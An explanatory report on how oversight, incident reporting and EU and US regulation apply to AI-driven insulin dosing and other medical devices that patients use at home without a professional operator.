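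More frequent contact worked somewhat better in Abu Dhabi. *Effect of an Intensive, Integrated Telehealth Intervention on Glycemic Control* (Deeb, Eldeeb and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 105 children and adolescents who injected insulin and wore a sensor. Each had 12 weeks of routine care and 12 weeks with an added weekly phone call from a diabetes educator, in random order. The calls lowered HbA1c by 0.29 points and raised time in range by 6.2 percentage points, or about an hour and a half a day. Time below 70 mg/dL was already low and did not change. Patients who had the calls first tended to lose the benefit when the calls stopped.

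The educators also taught families how to respond to abnormal readings and helped with connection problems, so the trial can't separate the effect of reviewing data from the effect of talking to someone every week. Wider evidence on remote care for children with type 1 diabetes is inconsistent, according to the review *The impact of telemedicine on pediatric type 1 diabetes management*.

Staff time limits how far clinics can extend any of this. Crossen and colleagues' clinic treats about 800 young people with type 1 diabetes. Applying the reported times to a clinic of that size gives:

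| Approach | Staff time per patient | Staff time for 800 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, with ranking software | 1.3 minutes a week | 17 hours a week |
| Stanford, before the software | 3.2 minutes a week | 43 hours a week |
| Monthly data review (Crossen and colleagues) | 17.2 minutes a month | 53 hours a week |
| Weekly phone call (Deeb and colleagues) | 20 minutes a week | 267 hours a week |

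The weekly calls would need almost seven full-time educators. Stanford's times are the staff's own estimates. A complete review of one patient takes about 15 minutes, but the times are low because the software lets educators skip patients who are doing well. They also skip patients whose faulty sensors show good readings, so those errors can go undetected.

Reviews often lead to changes in treatment. *Improving Clinical Outcomes in Newly Diagnosed Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that in an early group of 30 patients at Stanford, educators reviewed the data an average of 15 times between clinic visits and changed doses an average of five times. Such changes can correct an app's bad settings, but neither of the randomized trials measured the detection of faulty devices or wrong dose advice as an outcome.

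### A second opinion on the same numbers

Remote review restores three of the four functions of supervision: trained judgment, some power to intervene and a shared record. It usually doesn't restore the fourth, independent measurement, because the reviewer sees the same sensor data as the device. If a glucose sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high, a patient whose true average is 150 appears to average 170, and a careful clinician may increase the insulin as a result.

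A sensor that reads falsely low, like those in the Libre 3 recall, could cause the opposite mistake. The false lows could push the patient past Stanford's 4% threshold, and an educator would then look for a way to prevent lows. *Insulin dose adjustment policy for certified diabetes care and education specialists* describes the program's rule that educators may change doses by up to 10–20% or one unit. A patient who takes 40 units a day could have their dose cut by up to 8 units while their true glucose was already too high. The rule at least prevents a larger cut before anyone sees the result of the first one.

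Faster review can also miss wrong readings that look safe. *Evaluation of a Diabetes Remote Monitoring Program Facilitated by Connected Glucose Meters* describes a randomized trial with 119 people with type 2 diabetes, in which coaches contacted patients when an uploaded meter reading was above 400 mg/dL or below 50 mg/dL. This is much closer to live supervision than a monthly review. But if a faulty meter shows 130 mg/dL when the true value is 45 mg/dL, the coach has no reason to call.

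The effect of falsified data depends on where the attacker alters them. A change made on the patient's phone reaches both the dosing model and the clinic. If the attacker alters only the copy that goes to the dosing model, the clinic may still receive the true readings, but someone would have to compare the two records to notice the change.

Remote heart monitoring can fail in similar ways. Records collected by Mitra and colleagues include a 2020 recall of eight BodyGuardian heart monitoring kits, which could send inaccurate data to the monitoring center because the company had not validated the link between the phone software and the monitors. In a 2019 report on the Zio AT monitor, a Bluetooth problem led to a missed rhythm disorder. In a 2024 report on LINQ II, a monitor implanted under the skin, an AI algorithm classified an episode of atrial fibrillation as false. If software dismisses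 an episode before a clinician sees it, the clinician may never review it. These individual incidents can't show how often remote heart monitoring fails or how many strokes it prevents.

The main objection to remote review is that it usually adds no reference measurement, but a clinician on the phone can ask how the patient feels and have them do a fingerstick. This may be the most useful thing a remote reviewer can do about a suspect sensor. A reviewer who knows when the patient changed sensors may also notice that the average reading jumped on the same day.

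HbA1c is another independent check, because it comes from blood rather than the sensor. Crossen and colleagues mailed test kits to some families, so it doesn't require a visit. Clinics commonly estimate HbA1c from sensor data with this formula:

estimated HbA1c (%) = 3.31 + 0.02392 × average glucose in mg/dL

An average glucose of 150 mg/dL gives an estimated HbA1c of 6.9%, and an average of 170 mg/dL gives 7.4%. If the estimate from the sensor data is 7.4% and the blood test shows 6.9%, the sensors may be reading too high. However, many people's HbA1c differs from the estimate by half a percentage point for biological reasons. The test is also a poor way to find one bad sensor, because two weeks of readings that are 20 mg/dL too high raise a 90-day average by only about 3 mg/dL, which changes the estimate by less than 0.1 percentage points. HbA1c is more likely to reveal an error that persists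 from one sensor to the next.

### Faults that show only across many devices

A manufacturer can find some faults without a reference measurement for any patient. If 1% of sensors normally lead to a complaint about false readings, a batch of 10,000 should produce about 100 complaints, give or take 10 or 20 by chance. If one batch produces 160, something is probably wrong with it. None of those 160 customers could have told from a single sensor whether the batch was faulty or theirs was one of the usual 1%.

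Uploaded readings could reveal a fault even if nobody complains. Suppose that the average glucose of individual users varies with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL. The average for a random group of 10,000 users varies far less:

30 ÷ √10,000 = 0.3 mg/dL

A batch that reads 5 mg/dL too low would stand out clearly. The calculation depends on similar people receiving every batch. If the company ships one batch mainly to children's clinics, its readings will differ even if the sensors are accurate. Comparing each person's readings before and after a change of sensor would be fairer.

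Manufacturers can check returned sensors against an actual reference by testing them in a laboratory, in a solution with a known amount of glucose. This depends on patients keeping sensors that they would normally throw away.

Comparisons between batches don't help when every device has the same fault. If a model forecasts badly after exercise for all its users, there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Averages across users would also hide an attack on one patient. In systems assembled from several companies' products, the sensor company may have only glucose data and the pump company only insulin data, so neither may notice that the combination is failing.

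Abbott traced the Libre 3 fault to one production line, which no patient could have done. It credited internal testing with finding the fault, rather than complaints or uploaded readings, so the case doesn't show that comparing customers' data would have found it faster. By the time Abbott wrote to customers, it had linked hundreds of serious injuries to the sensors.

### What adverse event reports leave out

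Regulators and outside researchers usually can't see a company's data, so they depend heavily on adverse event reports. For a home device, a report often begins when a patient notices a problem, suspects the device and contacts the company. Errors that the patient blames on something else go unreported, so the number of reports can't be used as an error rate.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports filed with FDA from 2010 to 2023, drawn from a set of 823 ML-enabled devices. Basic information was often missing:

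| Information | Missing for ML-enabled devices | Missing for medical devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The first row rules out any direct comparison between home and hospital use, because not one of the 943 reports gives the location.

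The nearest substitute is to look at products sold mainly for home use. The Dario glucose meter, which works with a phone app, accounted for 275 of the reports, including 42 of the 84 that described injuries. Most of the Dario reports concerned incorrect glucose readings. These counts don't show that home devices are riskier, because the database doesn't record how many people use each product. The 275 reports would be about one for every 18 users if the meter had 5,000 users, but one for every 364 if it had 100,000. Babic and colleagues add that the company may be more diligent about reporting.

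Labels in the database can also mislead. The only two reports classified as deaths both involved Dario users, but according to the descriptions, neither death had a known connection to the meter. Follow-up was also difficult. In one case the company wrote that the user "refused to troubleshoot", and in another the user never replied. A hospital can set a suspect device aside for an engineer, but a company investigating a problem at home depends on the customer's cooperation.

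The standard categories fit broken parts better than learned models. About 91% of the reports describe a malfunction, but a model that works exactly as built can still make worse predictions for one group of patients or become less accurate as its users change, and neither problem looks like a malfunction to the user.

### Evidence before sale and recalls afterwards

If reports after sale are this patchy, testing before sale has to do more of the work. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that FDA had authorized by August 2024. They combined FDA's adverse event database with safety notices from 18 European countries and looked for characteristics that predicted a recall. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices:

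| Clinical performance study reported before sale | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a reported study were about three times as likely to have been recalled, but the difference shrank once the researchers allowed for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported problems, their model estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it didn't. The ranges around both estimates are wide and overlap almost completely. Devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. The paper's summary overstates the strength of the evidence for this link.

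Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a device, compared with 2.1% of standalone software, which includes apps on patients' own phones. Standalone software may fail less often, or people may notice a broken part more readily than a wrong prediction.

Ren and colleagues did not compare devices by where they are used, so their study can't show whether home devices have more recalls. It does show that the public records gave little warning. The researchers found no matching adverse event report or safety notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, though they searched by product and company name and may have missed some. The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days, and a quarter of the recalled devices were recalled about three years or more after authorization.

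## Who is responsible when the patient is the operator

A hospital that uses an AI medical device has legal duties, such as training staff and reporting serious accidents. Patients have no such duties, and few people would want to fine someone with diabetes for keeping poor records. But when a device has no professional user, the tasks the law assigns to that user either pass to someone else, usually the manufacturer, or don't get done.

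### The missing deployer in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides most duties for high-risk AI between the provider, which develops the system or has someone develop it and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An AI medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most software that guides treatment. The provider of an insulin-dosing app is normally its manufacturer.

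The patient is not a deployer under the EU AI Act, because the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* leaves out anyone who uses AI in "a personal non-professional activity". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, a copy of the amended text on the Act's scope, also excludes the obligations of individuals whose use is purely personal. The law firm Freshfields likewise reads "deployer" as strictly limited to professional use. By the same reasoning, a parent who runs a child's insulin pump isn't a deployer.

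The European Commission's *Article 26* summarizes what deployers of high-risk systems must do. At home, most of it lapses:

| Deployer's duty | In a hospital | When a patient uses the device alone |
|---|---|---|
| Provide competent human oversight | The hospital assigns trained staff | Nobody has to |
| Monitor the system and report risks and incidents | The hospital | Nobody has to, though the manufacturer must monitor its products in general |
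| Keep logs for at least six months | The hospital, for logs it controls | The manufacturer, for logs it controls |

The last row depends on where the software runs. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, deployers have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Providers have a matching duty, so a manufacturer that runs its model in the cloud has to keep the records of a patient's forecasts. If the model and its logs exist only on the patient's phone, nobody has to keep them, and the evidence of a wrong forecast could disappear when the patient buys a new phone.

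The gap is narrower when professionals are involved. A clinic whose staff review patients through the manufacturer's software is using it professionally, so the clinic is probably a deployer. The same goes for a home-care agency whose nurse operates a patient's pump. But a clinic that looks at the data once a month would not become responsible for overseeing every dose in between.

### What the manufacturer still has to do

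The Act's article on human oversight (*Article 14*, Future of Life Institute) requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people don't have to be professionals, so a patient can be the overseer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. On a ward, a measure for the deployer might be an instruction to confirm the sensor reading with a blood test before each meal. At home there is no deployer to follow that instruction, so the manufacturer would have to turn it into a feature, such as an app that asks for a fingerstick before a large correction dose. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, also mentions built-in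 constraints that the system cannot override. A maximum insulin dose is one example.

The meaning of effective oversight is less clear overnight, when an automated pump is in use but its wearer is asleep and can't oversee it. A strict reading of the article would require the manufacturer to rely on dose limits that work without the patient. A more lenient reading would accept an alarm loud enough to wake most people, since oversight only has to suit the context. The wording supports either reading, and nobody has had to apply it to a medical device yet.

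The Act's definitions also fit homes poorly. It defines instructions for use as information that the provider gives the deployer, for example, and the patient isn't one. Device law fills this gap. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which already applies, counts both healthcare professionals and lay persons as users, and its Annex I has a section on devices for lay persons. Manufacturers of these devices must:

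- allow for the skills and means that lay persons have, and for variation in their technique and surroundings
- provide instructions that a lay person can easily understand and apply
- reduce the risk that users handle the device wrongly or misinterpret its results
- where appropriate, include a way for the user to verify that the device will work as intended at the time of use, and a warning if it has failed to give a valid result

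The last requirement comes closest to replacing the missing professional. Patients can check a sensor reading with a fingerstick, but they can't check a 60-minute forecast that way, and a device can't warn them of a steady sensor error it doesn't detect.

The MDR also covers security. According to Niu and Lam, it requires that devices have the necessary protection and not fail because of an attack. They find the accompanying EU guidance fairly general compared with the FDA's.

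### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

None of the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to medical devices yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a law known as the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards that manufacturers need were late. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets these dates:

- July 27, 2026: the Omnibus entered into force.
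- August 2, 2027: deadline for the Commission to specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit for products that already have equivalent rules.
- August 2, 2028: the high-risk rules begin to apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The original date was a year earlier.

These rules don't apply to systems already on the market on the last date unless their design changes significantly. A dosing app sold in July 2028 could therefore remain in use for years without meeting the AI Act's oversight requirements, although the MDR would still apply to it.

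The 2027 decision may matter more to patients than the delay. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the aim is to remove duplicate requirements without reducing protection. The Commission can limit several articles, including the one on human oversight. To limit that one, it would have to decide whether the MDR's lay-user section offers equivalent protection. The two overlap only partly, since being able to verify that a sensor works is useful but doesn't let a patient overrule the algorithm that acts on it.

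A larger change is pending. Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a law firm's commentary written before the Omnibus passed, describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the primary framework for medical AI. The proposal would move medical devices to a section of the AI Act's list of regulated products where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The article on human oversight isn't one of them, though the EU could still add similar requirements to device law later.

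### American rules for home devices

American law has no direct counterpart to the deployer. FDA mainly regulates manufacturers, and its rules cover more software when the user is a patient rather than a professional. Since 2016, the legal definition of a medical device has excluded some software that only supports a health professional's decision, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exemption, so an app that tells a patient how much insulin to take is a medical device.

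FDA's 2014 guidance on home-use devices covers those intended for any place outside a professional healthcare facility. It asks manufacturers to consider the user's eyesight, dexterity, understanding and stress, as well as household conditions such as noise, children, pets and power cuts. It also recommends testing designs with people who resemble the real users. Such a test could have caught the problem in Reyes and colleagues' study, where volunteers couldn't tell whether they had set a monitor's alarm loud enough. But these are recommendations, and FDA wrote them before most machine-learning models reached patients.

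The cybersecurity rules are binding. Since March 2023, a manufacturer that seeks authorization for a device with software that can connect to the internet has had to provide:

- a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale
- processes that give reasonable assurance of security, including making updates available
- a list of the software components in the device

The law covers much of what a household can't do for itself, but it can't ensure that patients install updates or secure their routers. It also applies only to new submissions, so an old insulin pump can stay in use without meeting its requirements.

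The FDA also publishes guidance on device cybersecurity before and after sale. Niu and Lam point out that under both the American and the European rules, the manufacturer decides how to analyze threats and how deeply, and the regulator then reviews the result. The review may be thorough, but they found no formal mechanism for an independent body to test how well a product resists attack.

In January 2025 FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends that manufacturers explain to users how the AI works and describe how they tested it, and also covers monitoring after sale. Mitra and colleagues, who still called it a draft later that year, list the risks that the guidance links to cyberattacks, including corrupted training data and a decline in accuracy that an attacker causes on purpose. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers even when it is final, so finalizing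 this draft would not by itself create a legal duty to monitor a model used at home.

### Who must report an accident

If a falsely high sensor reading leads to an insulin overdose that seriously injures a patient in an American hospital, the hospital must report it to the manufacturer within ten working days of learning that the device may have contributed. If the patient dies, the hospital must also tell the FDA. Nursing homes and outpatient treatment centers have the same duties.

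A patient or relative at home can report the event to FDA or the manufacturer but is not required to. Physicians' offices are also exempt, so a private endocrinologist who hears about the overdose at the next appointment has no federal duty to report it. A home health care group counts as a reporting facility, but its duty covers only patients under its care, not the many people who manage diabetes by themselves.

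The manufacturer usually files the first compulsory report, and generally has 30 days to do so after learning of a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either. But it has to learn of the event first, which may help explain why so many reports on home devices lack basic details.

The European system has a similar weakness. Under the MDR, manufacturers must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died. Member states must encourage patients and professionals to report incidents, but the MDR doesn't require patients to do so. The AI Act's incident reports will add little, because for medical devices they cover only breaches of fundamental rights.

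Requiring patients to report faults would probably achieve little, since they can't report a fault they haven't recognized. A manufacturer could make reporting easier by adding a button to the app that sends the suspect reading, the recent doses and any fingerstick result. The patient would still have to suspect the device, but wouldn't have to find the right form or remember the sensor's serial number.

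### Where wellness products end and medical devices begin

All of these American rules depend on whether a product counts as a medical device. FDA doesn't apply its device requirements to low-risk products intended only for general wellness, such as apps that encourage exercise or better sleep.

In January 2026 FDA revised its wellness guidance to cover more wearables. A product that estimates blood pressure or glucose without piercing the skin can now qualify as a wellness product if its maker intends the numbers solely for wellness. The maker must not present it as diagnosing or treating disease, or as a substitute for an authorized device, and its output must not guide medical treatment. Apple's hypertension feature is still a medical device because it looks for signs of a specific disease.

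The line between a wellness product and a medical device depends on intended use, but a patient can use a wellness reading to make medical decisions. A wristband might estimate glucose so that healthy people can see how their bodies respond to meals. If someone who takes insulin wears it and it shows 140 mg/dL when their true glucose is 60, nothing on the screen may look wrong. The maker could correctly say that it never intended the reading for dosing. FDA has warned people with diabetes not to rely on watches and rings that claim to measure glucose without piercing the skin, because wrong readings could lead to dangerous doses.

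The looser rule gives people cheap access to information that may improve their habits, but they lose FDA's review before sale, the cybersecurity requirements and mandatory accident reports. That trade is reasonable for a step counter but less so for a glucose estimate, unless the maker can keep people who take insulin from relying on it.

### What manufacturers disclose

Patients and clinics have little public information for comparing the security of authorized devices. For over 65% of the devices that Mitra and colleagues checked, the public summary described no security assessment or an inadequate one. A few of the remaining manufacturers used proprietary methods, which outsiders can't easily judge. The others used established methods that the researchers also consider insufficient for connected AI devices.

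The main objection to this finding is that the researchers had access only to public summaries, not the full submissions. FDA reviewers also see confidential test results and design documents, which a manufacturer may leave out of a summary of a few pages. The researchers' figure therefore measures what manufacturers disclosed, not how secure the devices are. Many of the devices also reached the market before the 2023 cybersecurity law. Finally, the researchers judged adequacy by their own view that an assessment should cover the whole connected system, and they have developed tools for doing that.

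The objection rebuts the charge that manufacturers did no work, but patients still can't tell a well-tested pump from a poorly tested one. More detailed summaries would help clinics and researchers, though publishing every weakness could also help attackers.

Patients may not put much pressure on manufacturers even if they get better information. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 US patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that looks for atrial fibrillation. From each of 16 pairs of labels, participants chose the device they would trust or accept. Regulatory approval, high accuracy, oversight by a healthcare provider and a benefit over usual care each made participants 14% to 19% more likely to trust the device. Information about how the company managed safety problems had less influence.

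That comparison isn't quite even, because some labels left out provider oversight but every label mentioned either proactive or reactive safety audits. The result therefore shows that the type of audit mattered little, but it doesn't show that participants would accept a device with no audits. The choices were also hypothetical. Still, the influence of regulatory approval suggests that many patients treat it as evidence that someone competent has already checked the device.

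### Technical standards

Standards turn general legal duties into engineering tasks. Manufacturers commonly use ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), a draft technical specification, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. The draft adds no requirements to that standard and doesn't cover large language models or other generative AI. The final vote on it closed on May 21, 2026.

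Several of its recommendations address problems that are common at home. Manufacturers should count silent failures, which a device doesn't report to the user, when they judge the overall remaining risk. If they can't estimate how likely a harm is, they should judge the risk by the harm's severity alone. For example, nobody knows the probability of a targeted attack on one patient's glucose readings, but such an attack could be fatal, so a manufacturer following the draft couldn't dismiss it as too rare to matter.

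The draft also keeps ISO 14971's order of priority for reducing risk:

1. Make the design itself safe, for example by rejecting unrealistic data entries.
2. Add protective measures, such as alarms, human oversight with a way to intervene, and safe behavior when the connection drops.
3. Give users safety information and, where appropriate, training.

Abbott's advice to do a fingerstick when a reading doesn't match the symptoms belongs in the third category. An app prompt before a risky dose would be a protective measure, so a manufacturer should consider it before relying on an instruction in the manual.

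Under ISO's draft, manufacturers should consider whether they need to monitor the model's performance after sale. If they decide that safety requires it, their plan must specify the methods and the data. For a model that retrains, the plan may also include a way to return to an earlier version, which would help if a faulty batch of sensors had corrupted the new one.

For security, the closest match is the IEEE 2621 series. The IEEE Standards Association's *Addressing the Need for Protecting Cybersecurity in Connected Diabetes Devices* describes these standards, which cover glucose meters, continuous sensors, insulin pumps, smart pens, automated dosing systems and the phone apps that control them. The standards also account for old phones and for patients who combine parts with different security protocols. A manufacturer can aim for a basic, enhanced-basic or moderate level of assurance and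 have its product assessed under an accompanying program.

Such a program could provide the independent assessment that Niu and Lam found missing from government guidance. They describe an earlier effort with the same aim, the DTSec standard from the nonprofit Diabetes Technology Society. But a certificate for a sensor doesn't cover an uncertified phone or router, and a secure connection will still transmit a wrong reading from a faulty sensor.

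### Proposals for closing the gap

Mitra and colleagues want manufacturers to do more security assessment before sale, arguing that this protects patients and costs less than dealing with threats afterwards. Recall figures from Ren and colleagues give some support to a similar demand for clinical studies before sale, although the link between clinical studies and recalls weakened once the researchers accounted for other differences between devices.

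Testing before sale is good at finding common problems but poor at finding rare ones. If a trial records no cases of a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of patient-years observed, at 95% confidence. In the Control-IQ trial, 112 people used the automated system for six months, or 56 patient-years, and none had severe hypoglycemia:

3 ÷ 56 = 0.054, or about 5 cases per 100 patient-years

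To show that a fault harms fewer than one user in 1,000 per year, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 patient-years without a case. A long wait for that evidence would deny people the device's benefit in order to rule out a harm that might not exist. In the trial, the automated system added 11 percentage points to time in the target range, or about 960 hours a year for each patient.

This is an argument for compulsory monitoring after sale, when thousands of people use the device. Babic and colleagues, who found much information missing from FDA's reports, consider the current reporting system poorly suited to AI devices. The EU is moving in this direction. Under the amended AI Act, providers of high-risk systems need a monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template by September 2, 2027. The main drawback for patients is less privacy, since the manufacturer has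 to collect data from their bodies and phones. Monitoring also misses people who don't upload their readings, and it finds a fault only after some users have encountered it.

Requiring clinician sign-off would bring a professional back into the process. FDA's clearance of DreaMed Advisor Pro already takes this approach, and participants in Zhu and colleagues' experiment valued provider oversight. Whether it is practical depends on what clinicians must approve. If a clinic had to approve four doses a day for each of 800 patients, at one minute per dose, it would need 53 hours of staff time every day. Patients would also have to wait for approval before eating. Approving changes to the settings every few weeks is feasible, but it leaves each dose unsupervised, and patients without a regular clinic might lose access.

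Industry groups and some regulators favor lighter rules. MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, had recommended postponing the high-risk rules. Its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) notes that medical technologies must still meet parallel requirements under the AI Act and device law. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would largely remove that overlap, and FDA's wellness revision lets some products reach consumers without device review. Manufacturers have a commercial interest in lighter rules, but duplicate paperwork does take money and engineering time that could go into testing.

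The harm to patients depends on which rules are removed. Losing the requirement to build oversight into the product could harm them much more than losing a duplicate risk assessment, which would do little harm, because at home there is no deployer to make up for the missing oversight.
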